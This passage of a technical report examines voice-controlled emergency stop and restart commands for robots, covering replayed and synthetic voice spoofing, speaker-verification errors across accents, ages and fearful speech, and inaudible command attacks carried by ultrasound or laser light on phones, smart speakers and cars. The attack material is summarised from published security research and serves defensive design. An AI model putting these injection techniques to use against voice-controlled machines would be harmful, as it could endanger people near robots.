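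Adding noise to the original recordings had little effect on the same detector, so a general loss of quality does not explain the result. A loudspeaker and a room also change the balance of frequencies and add echoes, which probably removes the faint traces the detector needs. *ReplayFactor* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that two loudspeakers weaken high frequencies in different ways, so a detector that works with one may fail with the other.

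Training on replayed sound helps only partly. When Müller and colleagues added the echo patterns of their test setups to the training data, the error rate fell to 11.0%. It would presumably fall less for setups the detector had never encountered. In *EchoFake*, Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025) trained a detector on replayed recordings. Its equal error rate was 0.27% with familiar generators and devices, but 11.86% with new speakers, generators and devices.

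He and colleagues reduced that 11.86% to 3.05% with a detector that learns separately whether a voice is human and whether the sound is a replay. They also tested it on their own Chinese recordings, all replayed fakes. It recognised 97% of those from new generators and 83% of those from new devices, but only 74% when both were new.

Selvarajan and colleagues' detector, which was very accurate on ASVspoof 5, also missed many more fakes after replay. It caught 99.8% of the fakes in Zhang and colleagues' collection when it received them directly, but 57.6% after they were replayed.

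These percentages leave out recordings of real people. Müller and colleagues count a replayed human voice as genuine, and so do Selvarajan and colleagues, whose detector accepts 99.4% of such recordings. This is the right choice for a newsroom checking whether a politician really said something, but a robot's emergency stop has to distinguish live speech from a recording. Zhang and colleagues count replayed human speech as spoofing, and they found it particularly hard to detect because it contains no traces of synthesis.

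### Can people tell?

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online listening game in which 1,768 people judged clips from real speakers and 138 voice generators. The players recognised 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the genuine clips. They did worst on fakes from commercial services, catching 61.3%. In a similar game in 2021, players recognised 72.9% of the fakes and 72.7% of the genuine clips. People have become hardly any worse at catching fakes, but they now doubt real voices more often. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners caught about 73% of fakes, and hearing examples of fakes beforehand helped only slightly.

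The game presented difficult fakes more often than easy ones, which lowered the scores, but players knew that about half the clips were fake and could replay each one as often as they liked. Somebody who hears one word across a workshop has neither advantage, though they can look to see who is speaking. A supervisor who approves a restart over an intercom cannot see the speaker and, at the rates in the game, would accept about three in ten fake voices and doubt more than a third of the genuine ones.

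### Should a robot check who says "stop"?

The argument against verifying the speaker is that anyone in danger from a robot must be able to stop it, but verification rejects some genuine speakers. A spoken stop should therefore not depend on verification.

The principle that anyone in danger must be able to stop the robot should also cover people who see somebody else in danger. But it applies to the robot as a whole, so a robot with no voice control would satisfy it if everyone could always reach a button. The argument therefore also depends on the premise that in some emergencies a shout is the only way left to stop the robot. A factory that installs a spoken stop can hardly deny this, because the spoken stop is meant for those emergencies.

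There is good evidence that verification rejects some genuine speakers. The ASVspoof 5 organisers' verification system had an equal error rate of about 5% even without fakes, on recordings much longer than one word. An unfamiliar accent or a frightened voice may raise the rate further. Verification also shuts out people who have not enrolled, and a factory cannot enrol every delivery driver. Lowering the threshold until the check rejected hardly anyone would also make it accept nearly every impostor.

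A spoofing detector can reject genuine stops even when it works perfectly. Some people speak through a synthetic voice because they have lost their own to illness, and King mentions voice cloning for people with motor neurone disease. Such a person may well use a wheelchair-mounted arm, and the detector would reject their "stop" as artificial. It would also reject a "stop" from the user's daughter if she were watching over a video call and shouted through the tablet's loudspeaker.

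How much the missed stops matter depends on the robot. Suppose a word detector misses 5% of stop commands, speaker verification rejects another 5%, and a spoofing detector rejects 3.4%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the robot misses about 13%. If one emergency in five also depends on a person who has not enrolled, it misses about 30%, which is 25 percentage points more than with the word detector alone. With one emergency in 1,000 hours, the two checks are worth having only if they prevent at least this many false stops in that time:

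| Harm from one missed stop | False stops the checks must prevent in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Equal to 1,000 false stops | 250 |
| Equal to 10,000 false stops | 2,500 |
| Equal to 1,000,000 false stops | 250,000 |

For an arm that can crush a chest, the last row gives 250 false stops an hour, and nobody would keep using a robot that halted so often. For a light arm that can only bruise someone, the first row gives one false stop every four hours. A detector that just meets openWakeWord's target would produce twice as many, so the checks might be worthwhile, but raising the detection threshold is probably still better. In the earlier illustration, moving from the middle threshold to the high one removed 480 false stops and raised the share of missed stops by only 15 percentage points, without excluding visitors outright.

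### Sabotage, television and unsafe halts

A saboteur could repeatedly halt a production line by playing a recording of the stop command. Each stop costs money, and annoyed workers may mute the microphone. A saboteur could also keep pressing the red emergency stop button, but colleagues would see who did it, whereas they might not notice a loudspeaker.

Speaker verification is a poor defence against replayed and synthetic voices. Wang and colleagues found that synthetic voices raised their verification system's error rate far above the 5% it had with ordinary impostors, and a recording of an enrolled worker contains that worker's real voice. Verification would therefore block a visitor trying to stop the robot in an emergency much more reliably than a saboteur using a recorded or synthetic voice.

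The robot should also keep obeying spoken stops after the first few, because the next one might be real, but it should help people find the source. It could save the sound that triggered each stop, estimate the direction it came from, and alert a supervisor after, say, three stops in an hour. If the stops continued, the factory could fence off the robot before anyone turned the microphone off.

Broadcast speech can cause false stops by accident. When a character in a popular film says "stop", robots in thousands of homes might halt within the same second. Most households would restart theirs, but a user who cannot restart the robot alone might be left without a drink until somebody comes.

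*Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) describes a defence that uses a smart speaker's several microphones to tell live speech from replayed speech. But a robot that rejected all replayed speech would also ignore the daughter on the video call. The robot could instead slow down when a "stop" seems to come from a loudspeaker, and halt if somebody repeats it. Connecting the robot to the television's audio would also let software subtract the film's sound from what the microphone picks up, leaving a shout in the room largely intact.

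The case for checking is much stronger when stopping is itself dangerous. A forged stop could injure someone by making a legged robot fall over, or by freezing an arm that is helping a person stand and leaving them without support. If a false stop does as much harm as a missed one, the two checks in the example are worth having even if they prevent only one false stop in 4,000 hours.

If halting a robot can be dangerous, checking the speaker's voice does not remove the danger, because the rightful user can also say "stop" or press the red button at a bad moment. ISO 13850 requires that an emergency stop create no new hazards, so the designer first has to find a safe way to halt, such as having the robot lower its load or sit down before the power goes off. Once the robot can do this, it can let anyone trigger the stop. If no safe halt exists, the designer could limit the spoken command to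 slowing the robot down.

### Who may restart the robot

For a restart command, such as the "OKAY" that makes the arm resume, rejecting forgeries matters more than accepting every genuine command, which is the reverse of the priority for a stop. A forged restart could injure somebody who is freeing a trapped hand, whereas a forged stop or a wrongly refused restart usually causes only a delay.

General security advice does not always distinguish stop commands from other commands. MITRE's *Human User Authentication*, an entry in a catalogue of cyber defences, recommends that devices authenticate users before accepting commands, although it adds that strong checks are not always feasible in industrial control systems. A designer who applied this advice to every command would make the robot authenticate the user before stopping.

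*SoK* (2025), a review of humanoid robots' security, lists speaker authentication among the defences. It also describes access rules that blocked unauthorised commands on a TIAGo robot, with a reaction time of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 seconds. Any such check on a restart command has to finish before the motors get power, because an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second would travel 200 to 300 millimetres in that time.

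A physical reset button is the simplest protection, because sound alone cannot restart the robot. If the button is next to the robot, the person who presses it can also see whether anyone is in the way. However, some users cannot press a button. If a voice in a film stopped the robotic arm of a wheelchair user who could not press it, they would have to wait for a caregiver.

A verified voice would spare that user the wait. The check can also be more accurate than for a stop, because the user has time to say a whole sentence and repeat it after a rejection. But a longer sentence does not solve the problem of voices played through a loudspeaker. Selvarajan and colleagues' detector accepted 42% of replayed fakes and nearly all replayed recordings of real people. The robot could ask for a different random phrase each time, which would defeat an old recording but not necessarily a voice generator.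 A verified voice is too weak by itself for a robot that can injure someone.

Requiring both a voice check and a button press for a restart means that a forger needs the right voice and has to be at the robot. The button provides most of this protection, while the voice check mainly stops the wrong person, such as a child, from using the button. If verification rejects 5% of genuine attempts, about one restart in 20 needs a second try.

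| Restart requires | Could a loudspeaker alone restart the robot? | Could a user who cannot press a button? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical reset | No | No |
| Verified voice | Sometimes | Yes |
| Both | No | Only with a control that suits them |

In a factory, where someone can usually walk over to the robot, a physical reset is probably enough. At home, people who cannot use their hands could reset the robot with the chin switch, eye tracker or muscle sensors that many of them already use to steer their equipment. The robot could require a deliberate signal from that device together with a verified sentence. A loudspeaker could not produce the signal, and the sentence would guard against an accidental glance or twitch.

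With any of these options, the reset should permit a restart but not trigger it. If a separate spoken command starts the movement, someone could forge that command while the person who reset the robot is still within its reach, so the start command needs the same protection as the reset.

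## Voice commands that people cannot hear

People near a robot can usually hear a command played through a loudspeaker, even if the robot's software mistakes it for a live voice. Other attacks use signals that nobody nearby hears but that a microphone registers as speech, so a device may obey a command in a room that seems quiet. Researchers have shown this on phones, smart speakers and a car, but apparently not yet on a robot.

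### DolphinAttack

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) tested inaudible commands on 16 device models with seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Alexa and Google Now. Most were phones, tablets and computers, and the rest were a watch, a smart speaker and an Audi car. On every model, the researchers could wake the voice assistant, give it a command, or both. They got one phone to start a video call and another to switch to airplane mode.

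The attack's range varied from 2 to 175 centimetres. On nine of the 16 models, it worked only from about 30 centimetres or less, where the owner might well notice a stranger's equipment. The car was the closest thing to a moving machine, but the hidden command went to its navigation system and worked only from 10 centimetres away.

Background noise made the attack harder. In simulated office noise, the watch recognised both "Hey Siri" and "Turn on airplane mode" every time. In simulated street noise of 75 to 85 dB, it still recognised "Hey Siri" 90% of the time, but "Turn on airplane mode" only 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the second command's length, because one misheard word makes the whole command fail. AESOP's rule that moving takes more words than stopping may therefore also make inaudible movement commands harder to deliver.

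Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) later increased the attack's range against an Amazon Echo from 5 feet to 25 feet (7.6 metres). SurfingAttack (2020) sent hidden commands through solid material instead of air. The survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes this as a new path for inaudible attacks. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, by Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), showed that online audio or video can carry inaudible commands.

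### Light Commands

Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020), in *Light Commands*, found that microphones respond to light as if it were sound. They tested 17 devices, including smart speakers, phones, tablets, a camera and a thermostat, and all accepted commands carried by a beam of light. Some smart speakers did so from 110 metres, the length of the longest corridor the team could safely use. The range for phones was only 5 to 10 metres. In another test, a smart speaker accepted commands from 75 metres away, through the closed window of another building.

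One smart speaker recognised 39 of 40 laser commands at 20 metres and 27 of 40 at 25 metres, but none at 27 metres. The laser also needs a clear line to the microphone, so a wall or an opaque cabinet protects a device. CNN's *Researchers used a laser to hack Alexa and other voice assistants* (2019) suggests keeping smart speakers where nobody outside the home can see them. This is harder to do with a robot that drives from room to room.

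Through linked accounts, the researchers could also open doors and control cars, although voice commands alone were not enough to drive a car away. They unlocked a Ford and started its engine remotely, but the engine cut out as soon as someone shifted the car out of "Park". They could unlock a Tesla but not start it without the key nearby.

### How the makers responded

Google and Amazon told the BBC in 2017 that they were reviewing the DolphinAttack research (*'Dolphin' attacks fool Amazon, Google voice assistants*). Apple declined to comment (Sophos, *Your voice assistant can hear things you can't such as a hacker*, 2017). When CNN asked about Light Commands two years later, Google said it was reviewing the research, Apple declined to comment and Amazon did not reply. The researchers knew of no case in which anyone had misused the weakness.

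In 2020, the journalist Kelly Jackson Higgins reported that Amazon had made small changes to Alexa's software, for example to stop an attacker from guessing a PIN by trying every combination. Newer devices also had a cover over the microphone, but the researchers did not know whether this was a response to their work. They were then preparing to demonstrate the attack on a newer Echo.

The makers may have seen little urgency because a voice assistant could not do much damage. Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at University College London, told the BBC that "smart speakers are designed not to do harmful things". A robot arm can do harm during its normal work, so this reassurance doesn't apply to it.

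### Current devices and robots

Recent devices are still vulnerable. *SUAD* (2025) demonstrates a new inaudible attack on commercial phones, along with a defence. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) reports that hidden sound can still reach speech-driven AI models through ordinary consumer devices.

The evidence for robots is indirect. *SoK* lists commands sent by inaudible sound or by light among the threats to humanoids, but the experiments it cites for these used voice assistants. It also describes music that sounded normal to people but contained commands that the speech recognisers of robot dialogue systems picked up. This evidence is more direct, but it concerns speech recognition rather than a robot's movements.

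A robot with the same kind of microphone would probably be vulnerable too, since the weakness is mainly in the microphone. The maximum distance for an attack is much less certain. The range in the DolphinAttack tests varied almost a hundredfold between devices, and nobody seems to have measured it on a robot arm with its motors running.

### Blocking and detecting hidden commands

The most direct defence is a microphone that doesn't respond to signals people cannot hear. Zhang and colleagues found that an iPhone 6 Plus largely resisted their attack, as it obeyed none of their commands and they could wake its assistant only from 2 centimetres. Guenevere Chen, one of NUIT's developers, says in UTSA's *Uncovering the unheard* (2023) that the manufacturers would need to fix the microphone design. For attacks that use light, Sugawara and colleagues propose a barrier inside the microphone that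 blocks a straight beam but lets sound travel around it, though they did not test one.

A filter can also remove the unwanted signal if it acts before the microphone's electronics turn that signal into something like speech. Such a filter is difficult to add to a finished product. In *MetaGuardian* (2025), Ning and colleagues present a physical add-on for voice assistants and explain that an earlier shield design might need more than a dozen units to cover all the inaudible attacks. According to Sophos, the designer Gadi Amit raised another concern in 2017, that ignoring inaudible sound might make an assistant worse at understanding speech. A robot maker has an easier task than a phone owner because it can choose a resistant microphone before selling the robot and test whether that choice raises the rate of missed stops.

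A device with several microphones can detect hidden commands by comparing what each microphone picks up, because inaudible sound fades faster with distance than a voice does. A detector called EarArray uses this difference. According to *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications*, EarArray detected hidden commands with 99.0% accuracy and identified the attacker's direction with 97.89% accuracy.

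The same comparison between microphones might also detect an attack that uses a beam of light, because the beam can hit one microphone while the others register nothing. All the devices in the Light Commands tests had more than one microphone, yet they acted on a command that reached only one. Sugawara and colleagues suggest that device makers add the comparison, but warn that an attacker might find a way around it.

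Other detectors check the signal for traces that live speech lacks. Zhang and colleagues built a simple one that classified all 14 test clips correctly. Only seven were attacks, so at 95% confidence the detector could still miss up to about a third of attacks. Li, Ji and colleagues (2023) provide much stronger evidence in *Learning Normality is Enough*. Their software had an equal error rate of 2.23% on 383,320 samples from 24 devices.

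*MicGuard* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) aimed to detect several kinds of injected signal with one system. It reports an average AUC of 98%, where AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random genuine recording. *SUAD* reports that its defence blocked more than 98% of attacks.

*A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) describes trace-based detectors as unstable because they are sensitive to differences between microphones. A robot maker would therefore have to test the detector on the microphone it installs, and again whenever a supplier changes the part. According to the same paper, systems that emit sound to cancel the attack signal are more effective, but too bulky and short-ranged to protect a phone. Size and range matter less for a robot arm bolted to a factory floor.

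### What the robot should do with a suspicious command

*SUAD* points out that some defences respond to an attack by switching off the microphone. This is inconvenient on a phone, but on a robot it would also disable the spoken stop. Suppose somebody says "stop" twice an hour to correct a robot arm, and the detector wrongly flags 2.23% of these commands as attacks. It would switch off the microphone about 45 times in 1,000 hours, each time just after the person had tried to stop the arm.

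Ignoring only the flagged command would be better, but this extra check would make the robot miss more real stops. A 5% miss rate would rise to about 7.1% if the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated. For most robots, it is safer to obey a suspicious "stop" and record that it was suspicious.

Sugawara and colleagues write that any system might be vulnerable if it uses this type of microphone and acts without further confirmation from the user. A spoken stop has to act without confirmation, because the robot would keep moving while it waited for an answer. Some hidden stops will therefore get through. Where halting is safe, they are a nuisance. Workers who heard no command may spend hours looking for a fault in the arm. If the robot saves the sound that triggers each stop, they will find the command on the recording.

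A hidden "resume" command is even more dangerous than an audible forged restart, because someone within the robot's reach might pull back on hearing a strange voice say "okay" but would have no warning of a command they couldn't hear. A hidden movement command is just as dangerous when the robot is idle and someone is cleaning its gripper.

Speaker verification gives limited protection. The BBC reported that DolphinAttack would not work on a system trained to respond to one person's voice. But Sugawara and colleagues found that Apple's and Google's phones checked only the wake phrase, and a ready-made synthetic voice passed the check on all four phones and tablets they tested. On a robot, the check would have to cover at least the restart command itself.

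The researchers also suggest that a device ask a simple random question before it acts. An attacker outside a closed window may not hear the question and so be unable to answer it. This could make a restart safer, but a physical reset protects better against both hidden and audible commands.

### When the microphone goes silent

*A Survey on Amazon Alexa Attack Surfaces* (2021) describes how inaudible interference can also keep a device from picking up a genuine command. A broken microphone has the same effect. Detectors of hidden commands do not help in either case, because they look for commands that should not be there.

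The robot's software cannot distinguish a microphone that sends no signal from a quiet room unless the robot runs a self-test.

The simplest test checks that the signal is never completely flat. A working microphone always picks up some sound, such as a fan or the arm's own motors, so several seconds of perfect silence suggest a dead microphone or a cut cable. However, a microphone under a coat would pass this test, because some sound still gets through.

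The robot could detect a coat covering its microphone by playing a short tone through a loudspeaker and checking how loud it is at the microphone. To test the word detector as well, it could play a recorded "stop". The arm should stand still during this test, because the software might mistake a real shout at the same moment for the recording and ignore it. A robot that rejects all replayed speech could not use the recorded "stop".

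A recorded "stop" doesn't prove that the signal reaches the brakes. To check this, a worker could say "stop" at the start of each shift while the arm moves slowly, and see whether it halts.

How often to test depends on how long a fault may stay hidden. The following table assumes that a microphone fails once every five years on average (an invented figure) and that the next test always reveals the failure.

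| Test | Average time a fault stays hidden | Chance that the microphone is dead at a random moment |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 6 months | about 1 in 10 |
| Once a week | 3.5 days | about 1 in 520 |
| Once a day | 12 hours | about 1 in 3,700 |
| Once an hour | 30 minutes | about 1 in 88,000 |

If the recogniser misses 5% of commands and the microphones are tested daily, dead microphones cause only a very small share of missed commands. More frequent tests still help catch faults that come and go, such as a loose connector or a coat hung over the microphone after the morning test.

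Frequent tests can themselves cause false stops. If noise, such as a passing forklift, spoils 1% of hourly tests and the robot halts each time, it will halt needlessly about ten times in 1,000 hours. Repeating a failed test a minute later would reduce this to about once in 10,000 hours, if the two failures are unrelated. The robot could move slowly during that minute. If the second test also fails, it should halt and show a warning light, because people nearby may still believe they can stop it by shouting.

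## Accent, impaired speech, shouting and fear

A robot can miss a stop command because of who is speaking or how they speak, even with a working microphone and no attacker. The software has to recognise the word and, if the robot also checks identity, verify the speaker. Either step can fail on its own. The software may recognise a stranger's "stop" but reject the speaker, or it may accept a user with slurred speech whose "stop" came out as "top". Since a spoken stop should not depend on verification, recognition errors matter most when stopping a robot, and verification errors matter most when restarting it.

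### Recognising the word in different accents

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the recordings by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser had the lowest error rates, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%.

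The gap came from pronunciation. The recognisers' vocabularies contained 98 to 99% of the words that both groups used, and the gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. A one-word stop command would therefore not remove the gap, as it would if the cause were grammar or vocabulary.

The error rate also varied among Black speakers. Those in Rochester, New York, used few features of African American Vernacular English, and their median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. In Princeville, North Carolina, where speakers used about four times as many of these features, the median was 38%.

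Koenecke and colleagues suggest that Apple's recogniser may have done worst because it produced text while the person was still talking, whereas the others seemed to process the whole recording first. A supplier's accuracy figure for complete recordings may therefore overstate how accurately a recogniser would detect a spoken stop.

Speech recognisers have improved greatly since 2020, but a low average, such as the 3.24% in the da Vinci surgical robot study, can still hide a gap between groups of speakers.

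Perrakis, Hohenberger and Horbach (2013), in *Integrated operation systems and voice recognition in minimally invasive surgery*, had 74 people from five nations try two voice-control systems for operating-room equipment. Neither system was tied to one user's voice. Surgeons repeated an average of 2.4 commands with the Siemens system and 14.7 with the Karl Storz system, and only the Karl Storz system made functional errors. The averages combine all five nations, so they don't show how much accent contributed. But the sixfold difference between two products for the same job is a good reason for robot makers to have the people who will use a robot test the exact recogniser installed in it.

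Speakers can also adapt to the machine, as Japanese surgeons did when they re-recorded their commands for AESOP in a different accent. But a visitor who sees a robot arm hit somebody has had no practice in speaking to the robot this way.

### Verifying speakers from different groups

*Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (Hutiri and Ding, 2022) tested speaker verification on YouTube clips of celebrities, with one threshold for everybody. American men, the largest group, had average error rates. For Indian women, the system wrongly accepted other people 13 times as often as average and wrongly rejected the genuine speaker 1.3 times as often. Nationality is only a rough guide to accent, and the celebrities' nationalities came from Wikipedia.

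If a robot verified the speaker's voice before obeying a stop command, it would reject an Indian woman somewhat more often than average. The larger problem is that an impostor could restart the robot. If an impostor normally had a 1% chance of passing the check, the chance could be 13% on a robot enrolled to her voice. Raising the threshold for her alone would keep out more impostors, but it would also reject her even more often. Requiring a physical reset instead of a spoken restart avoids this problem.

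Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026) tested 18 publicly available verification systems on more than nine million pairs of recordings in *OpenSVBench*. They note that one recent system has an equal error rate of 0.14% on a standard test of celebrity speech. On accents and dialects, the 18 systems had an average equal error rate of 24.76%, and the strongest had rates of about 20 to 22%. Accent may not explain the whole difference, because the recordings also came from different sources.

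A single word is hard to verify in any accent. The average error rate on half-second clips was 31.2% in one collection and 36.1% in another. With three seconds of speech, it fell to 4.7% and 15.6%.

*SVeritas* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2025) found smaller differences between groups in clean recordings. With ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used verification network, the equal error rate was 5.18% for Black women and 3.90% for white women. Among men, the rate was lower for Black speakers (3.10%) than for white speakers (4.87%), but the test included only five Black men.

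The choice of network can matter more than the speaker's first language. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 networks on people speaking English as a second language. The average equal error rate ranged only from 15.9% for Arabic speakers to 18.2% for Hindi speakers. Across all the benchmark's experiments, the networks' error rates ranged from 9.8% to 41.5%. The five worst were general speech networks not trained to tell speakers apart, and they raise all the averages. Kamel and colleagues call their results descriptive because they could not confirm that the recordings in different conditions were comparable.

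### Children, older people and people with dysarthria

Baali and colleagues also broke down verification errors by age, using recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' speech. The table shows equal error rates for ECAPA-TDNN and ReDimNet, a newer network.

| Age | ECAPA-TDNN, female | ECAPA-TDNN, male | ReDimNet, female | ReDimNet, male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teens | 14.1% | 5.0% | 13.8% | 4.5% |
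| Twenties | 5.4% | 8.2% | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Forties | 4.1% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Sixties | 11.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Seventy and over | 6.6% | 12.0% | 1.6% | 8.9% |

Both networks did worst on teenage girls. Errors were also high for some older groups but did not rise steadily with age. The oldest female group had only 17 speakers.

In *FT-Boosted SV*, Tabatabaee, Liu and Espy-Wilson (2025) reduced the error rates of two speaker-verification networks for younger children by training the networks further on children's speech. This suggests that the networks' original training data included too little of it. Word detectors may have the same weakness, since a child's shorter vocal tract shifts speech sounds to higher frequencies. For children, recognizing the word matters more than verifying the speaker, because a child should be able to stop a robot but usually should not be able to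 restart it.

Dysarthria is slurred or weak speech caused by poor control of the muscles used in speaking. Some conditions that cause it, such as motor neurone disease, also prevent people from pressing a button, so users of assistive arms may need a spoken stop but have trouble saying it.

Kamel and colleagues found almost no effect of dysarthria on verification. The equal error rate was 31.8% for speakers without dysarthria, 32.6% for mild, 30.2% for moderate and 32.7% for severe dysarthria. With errors this high even for speakers without dysarthria, the test could easily have missed a real effect. It also did not measure whether a recogniser could identify the words. Someone with severe dysarthria may have a very distinctive voice and still be unable to say "stop" clearly enough for an ordinary detector.

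"Stop" is a difficult word for some of these users because it begins with two consonants in a row and ends with one that requires closed lips. A personal detector, trained on whatever word or sound the user can make most reliably, may work better. Some of the recordings should come from late in the day, when the user is tired, and the user should test the detector regularly if their condition is getting worse. A detector trained on a simple vowel might cause many false stops, so a switch the user can operate would still be a valuable second way to stop the arm.

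### How noise, effort and fear change a voice

Speaking louder takes more air pressure beneath the vocal folds, which also raises the pitch by making them vibrate faster. The mouth opens wider, vowels last longer, and a larger share of the sound's energy is at high frequencies. People make many of these changes involuntarily when they speak in noise, which is called the Lombard effect. Fear can tighten the throat muscles and make breathing quick and shallow. This may raise the pitch further, make the voice shake, or cut a word short.

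Shouting "stop" makes the vowel much louder, because it comes from the vocal folds, but adds less to the "s", "t" and "p", which are hisses and short bursts of air. A microphone across a hall may pick up a long "o" with faint consonants around it. A detector trained on people calmly saying "stop" at a desk may give that sound a low score.

Shouting can still help overall when noise is the main problem. The shout in the factory example was 30 dB louder than an ordinary voice, and in Lin and colleagues' drone test an improvement of that size cut the best network's errors from about 30% to 4%. In a quiet kitchen the extra loudness helps little, but shouting still changes how the word sounds. A frightened user may therefore be harder to recognise than a calm one at home, even if easier to recognise in a factory.

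### Verification of raised and fearful voices

The Lombard effect alone seems to be a minor problem for verification. Baali and colleagues used recordings of 54 people speaking normally and in noise (Lombard speech). With ECAPA-TDNN, the equal error rate for women was 1.05% when both recordings were normal speech, 0.99% when both were Lombard speech, and 2.50% when one was normal and the other Lombard. The added errors therefore came from the mismatch between recordings.

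Kamel and colleagues found a similarly small effect for shouting. The average equal error rate was 14.8% when both recordings were in a normal voice and 16.2% when the second was a shout. It was 20.9% when the second was a whisper, which matters because a person with a robot arm against their chest may only be able to whisper.

Fear had a much larger effect. The error rate was 8.3% when both recordings were neutral and 25.6% when the second was fearful, the highest rate for any of the seven emotions tested. Among the seven networks trained to tell speakers apart, fearful speech with other people talking in the background raised errors by 9.1 percentage points more than the sum of the two separate effects.

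The benchmark's software discards clips shorter than one second, so it does not test single words spoken in fear. If the 17-point rise from fear also applied to the half-second clips in Shangguan and colleagues' benchmark, the error rate would rise from 31% to 48%, little better than guessing. The effects of fear and short clips may not simply add, but verification from one word spoken in fear would probably be very unreliable.

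The fearful speech in this test came from actors. *A study of speaker verification performance with expressive speech* (2017) tested an older kind of verification system on natural podcast speech from 40 people. The system was reliable for neutral and moderately emotional speech, but errors increased as the emotion became stronger.

Podcast recordings also don't capture how people speak when they are in danger. SUSAS (Speech Under Simulated and Actual Stress), a collection of recordings from the 1990s, comes closer because it includes words spoken on amusement park rides and in helicopter cockpits, but people on a roller coaster still expect to get off safely. Researchers cannot ethically put volunteers in real danger from a robot to record how they shout, so laboratory error rates are probably lower than those in a real emergency.

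### A threshold set on calm speech

A fairly small drop in a detector's scores can cause many more missed stops. As an invented example, suppose a word detector gives calm, genuine "stop" commands an average score of 75 out of 100, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A threshold of 58.6 then misses 5% of calm commands. If stress lowers every score by 10 points, the same threshold misses 26%.

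| Drop in score under stress | Commands missed, threshold 58.6 | Commands missed, threshold 51.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None (calm speech) | 5% | 1% |
| 5 points | 13% | 3% |
| 10 points | 26% | 9% |
| 15 points | 44% | 20% |
| 20 points | 64% | 37% |

The lower threshold misses fewer commands in every row, but its miss rate rises by a larger factor. A 10-point drop makes its misses nine times as frequent, so a detector that misses only 1% of calm commands could still be a poor safety control.

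Lowering the threshold to 48.6 would bring the miss rate back to 5% after a 10-point drop in scores, but it would also cause more false stops. If the room also produces 1,000 other sounds an hour, with an average score of 25 and the same spread, about 0.4 of them per hour would exceed the original threshold of 58.6, but about 9 would exceed 48.6. Training the detector to give stressed speech higher scores would be better.

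Published equal error rates for verification can hide this effect because researchers find a new threshold for each condition, whereas a robot would normally keep the same one. Kamel and colleagues warn that their figures do not measure the risk at a fixed threshold. Their averages for neutral and fearful speech give a rough idea of the difference if we treat them as coming from a single network.

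This estimate assumes that the scores of genuine speakers and impostors follow bell curves of equal width, and that fear lowers only the genuine speakers' scores. At an equal error rate of 8.3%, the two averages are 2.77 standard deviations apart, and the threshold is halfway between them, 1.385 above the impostors' average. At 25.6%, the genuine speakers' average is only 1.31 above the impostors', just below the old threshold. A system that kept that threshold would therefore reject about 53% of fearful genuine speakers, twice the published rate of 25.6%.

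### Recording shouts and more varied speech

For verification, people can enrol with a shout as well as their normal voice. The Lombard results suggest that this would help with raised voices. It would help less with fear, which a factory cannot ask its workers to feel during enrolment. When both recordings were fearful, the error rate in Kamel and colleagues' test was 19.1%, compared with 25.6% when only the second was, so matching the emotion removed a little more than a third of the increase over neutral speech.

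A word detector that accepts any speaker needs no enrolment, but its designers should include shouts in the training data and in the recordings they use to set its threshold. Volunteers could shout "stop" from several distances while hearing factory noise through headphones, which would produce the Lombard effect while keeping the noise out of the recording.

More varied training data helps mainly with the kinds of speech it contains. One network in Shangguan and colleagues' benchmark was trained on the 3D-Speaker collection. Its equal error rate was 12.0% on dialects from that collection and 28.89% on accents from another. *Improving speaker verification robustness with synthetic emotional utterances* (2024) adds artificial emotional speech to the training data. This avoids recording frightened people, but the network may learn an unrealistic version of fear.

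Designers also have to test each group separately. If each person shouts once, showing that a group's miss rate is below 5% takes 59 people with no misses, so testing ten groups would take 590 people.

### More than one stop word

A frightened person may shout "no", "help" or a word in their first language instead of "stop". A detector can listen for several words, but each one adds false stops. Four words that each cause 0.5 false stops per hour would together cause about two. Words such as "no" and "hey" would probably cause many more because people say them so often. "Halt" is rarer in conversation. A workplace where many people share another first language could add that language's word for "stop".

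Extra words also give people a second chance, but as with a repeated "stop", whatever hid the first word will often hide the second.

### Listening for screams

Some people in danger scream without saying a word. *Analysis of Human Scream and Its Impact on Text-Independent Speaker Verification* (Hansen, Nandwana and Shokouhi, 2017) defines a scream as a sustained, high-energy sound without the structure of speech, which distinguishes it from a yell. Because a scream doesn't contain the word "stop", lowering the threshold of a detector for that word would mostly add false stops. To respond to screams, the robot would need a separate detector for loud, high-pitched, sustained voices.

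A scream detector should depend less on the speaker's accent or language than a word detector does, and it might work for some people who cannot pronounce "stop". But children playing, screams in films, and similar sounds from a grinder or worn brake could set off false alarms. Many people also scream only after they are hurt, when stopping the robot can limit the injury but not prevent it.

The robot could slow down for a scream, as it could for an unclear "stop", and halt only for a clear word. Where the robot's arm can crush someone, halting for a scream may still be better, especially in a factory, where screams are rarely playful.

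Checking who screamed would be little use. Hansen and colleagues found an older type of speaker recognition unreliable on screams. An earlier study, Nandwana and Hansen's *Analysis and identification of human scream* (2014), reported that human listeners could hardly tell who was screaming either. *Do human screams permit individual recognition?* was more positive, concluding from its own listening tests that screams do contain cues to identity. Better software might one day use those cues, but a robot would still have no reason to ignore a stranger's scream.

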